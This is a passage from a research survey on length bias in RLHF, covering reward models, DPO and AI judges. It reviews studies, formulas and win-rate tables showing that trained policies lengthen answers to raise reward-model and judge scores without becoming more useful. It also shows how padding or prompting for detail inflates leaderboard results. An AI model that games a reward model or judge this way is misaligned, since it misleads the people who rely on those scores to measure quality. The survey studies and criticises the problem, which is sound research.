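On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, which is harder to explain because length no longer predicted the winner in training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the bias may be harder to eliminate there. Another possibility is that the model had learned to reward something like detail or engagement with the question. If the longer of the eight sampled answers tended to have more of that quality, the correlation would remain, and some of the 0.62 would reflect the quality rather than a bias toward length itself.

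The experiment with low-confidence pairs tests whether a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, dominate training. Consistent with this, removing the pairs the model found easy lowered the correlation to 0.31 on Stack Exchange. It hardly changed the correlation on WebGPT, so the easy pairs cannot have been the only source of the bias there.

Adding off-topic pairs was the only change that reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy on any of them. These pairs train the model to reward relevance, which length doesn't help it judge. They may also slightly discourage a preference for length, because their winning answers were rejected in other pairs and so tend to be short. The improvement fits the view that reward models rely on length partly because they lack other clear patterns to learn.

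Later work has confirmed that length balancing has drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which it lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Balancing evidently removes the reward for length that adds information, as well as the bias.

### A second model to absorb the bias

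Also in October 2023, Shen, Zheng and colleagues reported length bias in *Loose lips sink ships*. Their reward models were trained on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had chosen the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. They plotted the scores of 4,000 model outputs against length and described the correlation as strong, but the coefficients in their appendix are more modest. On Anthropic's evaluation data, the Pearson correlation between length and score was 0.39 for a reward model based on the open model BLOOMZ, 0.28 for one based on LLaMA, and 0.18 for one based on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Length therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores from the BLOOMZ-based model and about 3% from the Alpaca-based one.

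These figures are much lower than those of Singhal and colleagues, perhaps because the two teams measured different things. Shen and colleagues appear to have pooled answers to different prompts, which adds variation unrelated to length. Their data also mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels. If judgments of harmlessness favour short answers, as Singhal and colleagues' separate test suggests, the length preferences in the two kinds of label would partly cancel out.

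Shen and colleagues explain the bias with a causal diagram. Some features of the prompt and the answer determine how well the answer serves the person's real intent, and so affect the true reward. Length is a nuisance factor correlated with those features, either because they share a cause or because annotators tend to prefer longer answers. Annotators' other prejudices and mistakes also affect the labels. The reward model is trained only on the text and the labels, so it learns a reward that depends on length as well as on the features that matter. It may then score almost perfectly on held-out data, where the same correlation holds, and still give misleading rewards during PPO, which produces answers unlike those in the data. However, the diagram is based on the assumption that length has no place in the true reward, so it leaves out cases where length is informative.

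To separate length from intent, Shen and colleagues used a technique called product of experts, in which two models make a joint prediction. The main expert is an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters. The other, which they call the bias-only expert, has 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. Before the smaller expert processes an answer, the method adds random noise to the numerical representation of each token. The noise obscures the meaning but leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

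During training, the method multiplies the two experts' outputs and adjusts both experts so that the joint prediction matches the labels. In simplified form, multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding the score gaps:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d_{\text{main}} + d_{\text{bias}})}}$$

where each *d* is the amount by which that expert scores A above B. Suppose A is longer, the bias-only expert puts it 1 point ahead, and the main expert is undecided. If A won, the joint prediction already gives the correct answer a 73% chance, and the correction to the main expert is proportional to the remaining 0.27. If B won, the joint prediction gave the correct answer only a 27% chance, and the correction is proportional to 0.73. Without the second expert, both corrections would be 0.5. The main expert therefore learns less from pairs that length explains and more from pairs where length points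 the wrong way. When training is complete, the researchers discard the bias-only expert and use the main expert alone to supply rewards for PPO.

The method reduced the bias without eliminating it. The correlation with length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. Accuracy for BLOOMZ rose from 66.9% to 67.5%. In the Alpaca experiments, ordinary PPO raised the average length of answers from 513 to 689, while PPO with the new reward model raised it to 586. Human annotators preferred the new policy to the ordinary PPO policy, with a win rate of 57.5% when ties count as half a win.

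The same annotators gave the new policy a win rate of only 54.2% against the SFT model. Together, the two figures imply that ordinary PPO would have won only about 47% of comparisons with the model it started from, so it may have produced longer answers that people liked no better. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their human evaluation used a limited number of samples, so a gap this small is only suggestive.

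It is also uncertain how well the bias-only expert isolated length, since nothing in its training targets length in particular. In one encouraging experiment, Shen and colleagues trained a policy on that expert's scores alone, and its answers reached an average length of 684, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. But on a second set of prompts from Anthropic's data, four of the five reward models used for evaluation, including the two debiased models, scored this policy higher than the policy from ordinary PPO. Either the bias-only expert had learned something of value besides length, or the debiased models were still rewarding some of the bias it had learned.

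### Where extra length stops paying

A correlation coefficient measures how closely data follow a straight line, but the effect of extra length on the score may change as answers get longer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, examined the shape of this relation, again with Anthropic's data. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from the answer's length alone, so its predictions showed how the average score changed with length.

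The score rose almost linearly with answer length up to 100 tokens, then more slowly and less steadily between 100 and 200. Beyond 200 tokens, Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the relation from noise. A policy trained on such a reward model would gain most from lengthening its shortest answers and little, on average, from lengthening long ones.

This curve may help explain why Singhal and colleagues found the weakest correlation on Stack Exchange. The SFT model's answers averaged 203 tokens there, compared with 100 on WebGPT and 59 on RLCD, so many of them would have fallen in the range where extra length made little difference. However, the thresholds come from a different reward model and different data, so they may not apply here.

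Scores would also level off if length stood for useful content. A second sentence often adds something useful, while a tenth may add very little. A simple bonus for each word would instead keep raising the score. But the noise at the upper end could also mean that the data contained too few long answers for the model to learn a consistent pattern. Zhao and colleagues doubt that human preference is entirely independent of length.

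Their results also allow a more direct comparison between the labels and the scores. The preferred answer was longer in 58% of test pairs and shorter in 40%. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the label in 80% of the pairs where the longer answer was preferred, but in only 59% of those where the shorter one was. So among pairs of unequal length, the model scored the longer answer higher in about 64%, while the labellers preferred it in about 59%. This gap of about five points is far smaller than the rough estimate for WebGPT, so the strong bias that Singhal and colleagues found is not typical of every preference dataset.

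Some newer reward models are biased against verbose answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems, using a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a version of the correct answer lengthened to about 480 words. An older model, released in 2023, could not tell the correct answer from the incorrect one when their lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues note that the developers of these models had curated the training data to eliminate the preference for verbosity.

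## How much of the gain from RLHF was length?

If raters prefer the longer of two similar answers 56% of the time, an accurate reward model scores it about 0.24 points higher. A policy that simply maximised the score would then never write the shorter one. A KL penalty may soften this only a little. If a policy can answer a prompt at either length, the odds that maximise the reward minus the penalty are

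$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{long})}{\pi^{*}(\text{short})} = \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{long})}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{short})} \times e^{\,(r(\text{long}) - r(\text{short}))/\beta}$$

With β at 0.04, the standard setting in *A Long Way to Go*, a reward gap of 0.24 multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 400. If the SFT model wrote the two answers equally often, the optimal policy would write the long one 99.8% of the time. A slight preference for length in the reward model can therefore make a policy choose the long answer almost every time, though real training stops short of this optimum and real answers differ in more than length.

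Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how much of RLHF's benefit came from longer answers. On two of their three datasets, length accounted for most of the rise in reward model scores. They also found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement in AI judges' ratings. The second result is better known, but it is weaker evidence that RLHF's gain came from length.

### Comparing answers of equal length

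If PPO improves answers in ways other than length, its answers should score higher than the SFT model's even when the two are equally long. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average scores within each bucket. They call the result the non-length reward gain:

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\right)$$

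where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bucket *b*, from both models together, and *N* is the total.

An invented example with two buckets shows how it works. Each model writes 100 answers.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 80, scoring 0 | 20, scoring 1.0 | 0.20 |
| After PPO | 20, scoring 0.1 | 80, scoring 1.1 | 0.90 |

The average score rises by 0.70, but short and long answers each improve by only 0.1. Each group holds half of the 200 answers, so the non-length reward gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 86% comes from writing long answers more often.

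The results for ordinary PPO were as follows.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 59 → 94 | 203 → 257 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 27% | 53% |

The 2% for WebGPT is probably an underestimate. PPO lengthened the answers so much that few buckets held answers from both models, and only those buckets allow a comparison. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The non-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack Exchange. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT, although the total gain there was much smaller in this run, at 0.20.

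Answers on Stack Exchange had little room to get longer, which may explain why it looks like the exception. They averaged 257 tokens, about the same as the 256-token limit Singhal and colleagues set for sampling, so nearly every answer must have reached the limit. They acknowledge this, and add that answers to technical questions may also be rewarded for qualities other than length. With a higher limit, the share of the gain not due to length might have been lower.

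These figures describe what the reward model rewarded, which may differ from what made answers better. The measure also counts any useful content that longer answers add as an effect of length, as does the length control on OpenAI's Reddit summaries.

### A reward for length alone

For a second test, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and ran PPO with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens:

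$$R^{*}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

*L* is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack Exchange. With a target of 156, an answer of that length scores 1, while answers of 100 and 212 tokens both score 0.64, so the policy gains nothing by overshooting. Training kept the usual KL penalty.

They then compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts, using the 12 simulated annotators from *AlpacaFarm* as judges. These annotators are built on OpenAI's models and may be biased towards long answers. Singhal and colleagues also tested the length-only reward without a KL penalty, and a baseline that took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model. Each cell gives the average length in tokens and the win rate over the SFT model.

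| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 58% | 94, 63% | 257, 58% |
| Length-only PPO | 118, 56% | 98, 64% | 252, 59% |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 163, 51% | 248, 58% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141, 48% | 117, 52% | 249, 57% |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so all the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. A reward based only on length did about as well against the SFT model as one trained on tens of thousands of preferences.

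Later papers often take this to mean that the gains from RLHF were mostly length, but only the Stack Exchange results fit that reading. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on concise vision-language models, calls it the cleanest precedent for a quality gain that is mostly a length gain. On Stack Exchange, all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote answers about half as long as ordinary PPO's and won nearly as often. Its answers were only 18 tokens longer than the SFT model's, while choosing the longest of eight SFT answers added 41 tokens and won only 48% of the time. On RLCD, the policy with the longest answers had the lowest win rate. If the judges had simply rewarded length, the longer answers would probably have won more often on both datasets.

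So training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. A policy can lengthen an answer by repeating itself, but repetitive text is unlikely under the SFT model and so incurs a large penalty. Adding description that the SFT model could have written incurs a smaller one. The penalty would then steer a policy rewarded for length towards fuller answers.

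The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from RLCD, where removing the penalty cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. The drops of three points on WebGPT and one on Stack Exchange are within the range of chance. Removing the penalty on RLCD also raised the average length to 163 tokens, well past the target of 120, so the answers may have lost because they were too long for casual conversation. Another possibility is that PPO makes a model's output less random, which could improve it whatever the reward. A run with a reward unrelated to length would help distinguish these explanations.

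Sample answers from ordinary PPO on WebGPT show both padding and improvement. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the model added discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, then concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. When asked which mixture a magnet will separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent most of a long paragraph on the other options. A judge would have had good reason to prefer the PPO model's answer to the magnet question because it was correct, which had little to do with its length.

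Direct comparisons between the length-only policy and ordinary PPO give another reason for caution. In the 2023 preprint, Singhal and colleagues reported that the length-only policy won 48% of these comparisons on both WebGPT and RLCD, but only 43% on Stack Exchange. The 48% results are consistent with a tie. The Stack Exchange result suggests that the ordinary PPO policy learned something useful from the reward model there that comparisons with the SFT model didn't reveal. The non-length reward gain was also highest on Stack Exchange, which supports this interpretation.

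### Trying to stop the growth

If PPO could raise reward without lengthening answers, discouraging length should push it to do so. Singhal and colleagues changed PPO in four ways: they tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards to damp fluctuations, subtracted a penalty for length, and replaced overlong answers in each training batch with other samples. They also trained policies with reward models built from modified data, including data in which length no longer predicted the preferred answer. The table gives average answer length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO, where 50% means equally good.

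| Policy | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42% | 59, 37% | 203, 42% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 97, 43% | 250, 45% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 82, 41% | 249, 46% |
| Length penalty | failed | 72, 44% | failed |
| Long answers omitted | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Reward model from balanced data | not run | 82, 44% | 148, 57% |

"Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training. Every successful change to PPO itself still produced longer answers than the SFT model and a lower reward than ordinary PPO. Tripling the KL penalty is a weak remedy in theory as well. In the opening example, the policy would still write the long answer 88% of the time.

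Singhal and colleagues take these results as evidence that length plays a major part in PPO, which seems right for reward model scores. The win rates are less discouraging, at least on WebGPT, where rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 and the judges liked the shorter answers almost as well. Much of the extra length under ordinary PPO therefore raised the reward model's score but did little to make the judges prefer the answers.

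On Stack Exchange, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers about a quarter shorter than the SFT model's and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. This was the most encouraging result, but it may overstate the improvement, because ordinary PPO's answers were probably cut off at the token limit and so were easier to beat. It still shows that PPO can produce preferred answers without lengthening them when the reward model has learned to reward something other than length.

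### How far the result reaches

Singhal and colleagues worked with small models, limited hardware and only public preference data. Their policies and main reward models had 7 billion parameters, and they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In the preprint they acknowledged that companies with larger datasets and more elaborate training, such as Meta with Llama 2, might not have the same problem. The 13-billion-parameter reward models in the 2024 version are only a small step up in scale and provide little evidence about the largest commercial models.

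The judges are another weakness, because if they favored long answers, a length-only reward would look good. Singhal and colleagues reply that on WebGPT and RLCD the length-only policy beat the longest-of-eight baseline with shorter answers, which a preference for length alone cannot explain. That reply is convincing, but it also weakens the claim that the gains came from length. Singhal and colleagues call the win rate useful context and give more weight to the reward scores.

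Their results also concern helpfulness. When they ran PPO with a reward model for harmlessness, answers did not grow longer, although they eventually began to look strange. PPO therefore doesn't inherently make answers longer.

The 2023 preprint and the 2024 version report the same main figures, including the reward gains, average lengths and win rates over the SFT model. The preprint calls the non-length reward gain "weighted reward gain". It gives the target length for Stack Exchange as 200 tokens and the token limit as 216, which the 2024 version changes to 250 and 256. The later figures are more plausible, because a target of 200 would not explain why the model's average length rose from 203 tokens to 252. The 2024 table leaves out the direct comparisons between length-only and ordinary PPO. The preprint presented length as a way to study RLHF's successes and failures, while the 2024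 version questions whether PPO's reported improvements are real.

### Length without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and reinforcement learning. It relies on the same relation between rewards and the best policy as the formula at the start of this section. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy also implies a reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

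DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on pairs of answers. The policy never generates answers during training, so it can't be rewarded for generating longer ones. One might expect this to prevent the growth in length.

DPO also made answers longer, though by less than PPO did on each dataset. When Singhal and colleagues applied DPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 59 to 68 on RLCD and from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange.

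*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported the same tendency in much larger models. The researchers trained Tulu 2, a family of open chat models from the Allen Institute for AI, with and without DPO. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

| Tulu 2 size | Win rate, before and after DPO | Growth in average length |
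|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 73.9% → 85.1% | 15% |
| 13 billion | 78.9% → 89.5% | 37% |
| 70 billion | 86.6% → 95.1% | 40% |

The table cannot show how much of each gain came from length, but a comparison with Zephyr-Beta suggests that a high win rate did not require very long answers. Zephyr-Beta, another 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on much the same preference data, won 86.3% of its comparisons, and its answers were nearly twice as long as those of the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. One of Tulu 2's developers wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that the team had noticed the difference immediately but did not understand its cause well enough to explain it in the paper. The two models had different base models and fine-tuning data. The post also notes that GPT-4 both rated the preference data and judged the results, so the win rates may be too high for both models.

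In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) show more clearly how DPO produces longer answers. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier work. Preferred answers averaged only 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries, but after DPO the model's answers were about twice as long, and far longer than most of the training data.

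Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset. On the policy's own answers, length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in the reward (correlations of about 0.55 to 0.68). They conclude that the length bias appears when the policy moves beyond the data, as it does with an ordinary reward model.

However, part of that contrast follows from the formula. An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, and in text the policy generates, each token adds a positive amount on average. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards, whatever they contain. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's training objective is sensitive to length, and reports that a corrected version shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. Some of the growth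 in length may therefore come from the algorithm rather than from a preference for longer answers.

As a remedy, Park and colleagues added a fixed term for length to DPO's prediction. This term works much like the bias-only expert that Shen and colleagues trained, but it uses a set amount per token instead of a second model.

On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked there. The version with the length term improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO exploits length first and then fails to learn subtler preferences. This is perhaps the best evidence that length can displace other improvements, though it comes from one small model. GPT-4's preference for longer answers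 would, if anything, have favoured ordinary DPO.

### Stronger models since 2025

No one appears to have directly replicated the length-only experiment on stronger models. Researchers have since mainly tested whether training can keep its benefits while answers stay short, and their results suggest that it can.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, against a reward model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ordinary GRPO lengthened the answers. To prevent this, Li and colleagues multiplied each reward *R* by a factor that shrinks with length:

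$$\hat R = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length for the group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 1, an answer of average length keeps half its reward, and an answer twice that length keeps a third. A worthless answer gets no reward, however short it is. The policy gained as much reward as under ordinary GRPO, with far fewer tokens.

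They also tested penalties that subtract from the reward, like the one Singhal and colleagues used. At every strength they tried, the policy quickly shortened its answers and performance dropped, because the policy could earn reward just by being brief. The form of the penalty may therefore at least partly explain why Singhal and colleagues' length penalty failed. They had taken that failure as a sign that length was hard to separate from reward.

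*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a similar result for PPO. Policies trained on reward models with less length bias did no worse on tests of reasoning and knowledge. These tests have right answers, so an AI judge's bias toward longer responses could not have hidden a drop in performance.

Newer models can also grow wordier for reasons unrelated to any evaluator's preferences. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that standard GRPO corrects long answers more weakly than short ones. It therefore penalizes long wrong answers less than short wrong ones, so training on wrong answers alone encourages length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a case in which answers kept getting longer but no better. It recommends changing how the algorithm averages its loss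 over tokens, without changing the reward.

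## Did AI judges share the preference?

GPT-4 both rated the preference data for Tulu 2 and judged the finished models. If a judge in that position favours long answers, the model learns to write them and the judge then counts them as an improvement. Suppose padding adds half a point to the judge's implicit score for an answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that has learned to pad will beat its earlier version in 62% of that judge's comparisons, even if its answers are no more useful.

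Researchers accepted this risk largely because human raters are expensive. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) estimated that a comparison by an AI judge costs about $0.05, one-fifteenth as much as one by a human rater.

AI judges favoured longer answers in 2023, as human raters often did, and GPT-4 probably favoured them somewhat more than people did. GPT-4 was much harder to fool with plain repetition than weaker judges were. For both AI judges and human raters, though, most of the evidence doesn't show how much they were rewarding length itself and how much they were rewarding the extra content.

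### Saying the same list twice

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested padding most directly. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed the test if it rated the padded answer above the original.

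Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures did not come from an inability to compare. With only 23 answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be from 1% to 28%, but its advantage over the other two is too large to be chance.

The human studies of 2023 did not include this test, though it covers only one crude form of padding. A judge can detect a repeated list and still reward a paragraph of unnecessary generalities.

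Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters in 85% of comparisons on the opening questions, while the raters agreed with one another in 81%. This result did much to justify using AI judges, and by late June 2023 LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* listed GPT-4's scores beside ratings from human votes.

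Some of that agreement may come from a shared preference for long answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), a paper on a tool for analysing evaluation results, examined the MT-Bench judgments and found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate whether GPT-4 or human raters were judging.

### More than people did?

Saito and colleagues wanted to know whether AI judges merely copied people's preference for length or exceeded it. They first had a small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a draw if the two verdicts differed. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers point out that this does not establish a bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

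They therefore turned to Anthropic's dialogue data, in which people had already chosen between two conversations, and checked how often GPT-4 made the same choice. It usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, and agreed much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of verbosity bias is the difference between the two error rates:

$$V = P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

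As an invented example, suppose people chose the longer answer in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40. A judge disagrees with them in 12 of the 60 and 20 of the 40, so its error rates are 0.20 and 0.50, and *V* is 0.30. The judge picks the longer answer 68 times, compared with 60 for the people. Saito and colleagues obtained a *V* of 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, a much smaller gap than the repetitive-list test suggested.

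A positive *V* does not by itself show that a judge favours length more than people do. A judge that ignored the answers and picked the longer one at random in 60% of pairs, as often as the people in the example, would have error rates of 0.60 and 0.40 and a *V* of 0.20. GPT-4's *V* of 0.328 is too high for this explanation. Suppose people chose the longer answer 60% of the time, which is close to the rate in Anthropic's data. GPT-4 would then have had to disagree with them in about two-thirds of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer to get that score without choosing the longer answer more often than they did. It mostly agreed with them in those pairs, so on this assumption it did choose the longer answer more often.

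A subtler problem is that the data contains only one person's choice for each pair. Many of that person's choices of the shorter answer may have been close calls in which most readers would have chosen the longer one. A judge that predicted the majority's choice perfectly would then disagree with the labels mainly in those pairs. Part of GPT-4's apparent excess preference for longer answers may therefore be the same sharpening that occurs in reward models, and a policy could exploit it just as easily.

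The preference also depends on the task. Saito and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 favoured shorter summaries when it graded them one at a time for faithfulness and coverage. Saito and colleagues also acknowledge that their own measure treats an answer three words longer the same as one three times as long.

### Counting different words

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (June 2023), an earlier study in the Tulu series, fine-tuned copies of the same 13-billion-parameter model on different instruction datasets. GPT-4 then compared their answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Across the fine-tuned models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens per answer, counting repeated tokens once.

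Unique tokens are a better stand-in for content than length, because repeating a sentence adds no new ones. The correlation fits GPT-4's success on the repetitive-list test, because GPT-4 could reject an answer that repeated everything and still favour answers with more varied text. The researchers doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, given how well it performed on other tasks. The correlation is also between whole models, and the datasets that taught long, varied answers, such as conversations shared by ChatGPT's users, probably taught other useful habits too.

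The differences had little to do with knowledge. The model trained on Flan V2, a collection of traditional language-processing tasks, answered 50.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but won only 3.2% of GPT-4's comparisons. The model trained on shared ChatGPT conversations scored 49.3% on MMLU and won 70.5% of the comparisons. A terse reply to an open-ended request can be a bad one, so GPT-4 may have been right to prefer the second model by a wide margin.

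Zheng and colleagues found a similar result. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 selected conversations, GPT-4's average grade for its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers and that people probably prefer too.

In one comparison, *How Far Can Camels Go?* found that GPT-4 and human raters favored different models. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter Tulu model a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data (43.4%). Human raters more often judged the larger model's answers acceptable, meaning that they did what was asked without significant errors or repetition. The two measures differ, since an acceptable answer can still lose to a more elaborate one. But GPT-4's ranking would have misled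 a reader who mainly wants a correct answer.

### Do judges reward information?

The best defence of AI judges is that they reward information, and that longer answers win because they contain more of it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument by splitting an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which usually grows with length. In terms of the earlier equation for a rater's score, the paper proposes that *b*, the reward for words as such, is close to zero.

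As a judge, GPT-4 evidently does not reward all added words. In one test, researchers changed GPT-4's answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval and had GPT-4 compare the new versions with its ordinary answers. Answers written out three times were three times as long but contained no new information, and they won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details lost by a wide margin. Asking for more detail raised the win rate to 65.8%, and asking for concision lowered it to 16.0%.

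The AI judge's preference for useful-looking length also had a limit. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers within set length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913. They attribute the fall to a loss of consistency in very long answers.

People judged the concise and detailed answers much as GPT-4 did. The researchers recruited 25 technology workers who knew language models well. These raters preferred the detailed version to the ordinary one 61.6% of the time, and the concise version only 10.8% of the time. If anything, they were harsher on short answers than GPT-4 was. For this model and these prompts, the results don't suggest that GPT-4 favored detail much more than people did.

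However, the defence depends on what counts as information. Hu and colleagues measured it by entropy, which reflects how varied a text is, not whether the reader needed what it contains. In their experiment, answers full of unrelated details had about the same entropy as ordinary ones. They also describe a case where the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 preferred an answer of well over 500 words while people preferred the much shorter reference answer. They argue that the excess length raised the answer's information mass and so inflated GPT-4's view of its quality. If so, a judge that rewards information in their sense can still be biased, because some of that information can be padding.

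More evidence against the defence comes from experiments on debate, in which language models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had debaters write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the debaters' ratings rose with the word limit. The paper reports that its AI judges favoured longer arguments even when their quality was lower. That is closer to a true length bias, though a judge may reasonably give a debater some credit for making more points.

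### Taking length out of the win rate

AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncontrolled because the people whose judgments they had studied showed similar biases. That reasoning became weaker once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard and developers had a reason to seek high scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a score could be raised. GPT-4 Turbo's baseline win rate was 50% because it was compared with itself. The rate rose to 64.3% when the model was told to answer with as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

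Their remedy was to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term for each of three influences:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta \ell}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δℓ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is its standard deviation, and φ is the weight the judge gives to length. The function tanh levels off at 1, so beyond a certain point extra length makes no difference. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction *x*. To obtain the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the middle term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

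Suppose that for some instruction the model and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.6. The judge then prefers the model's answer with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. Removing the length term lowers the probability to σ(−0.4), or 40%, which turns an apparent win into a loss.

The adjustment made the scores much less sensitive to instructions about length. Each cell in the table gives the win rates for concise, ordinary and verbose prompts.

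| Model | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |
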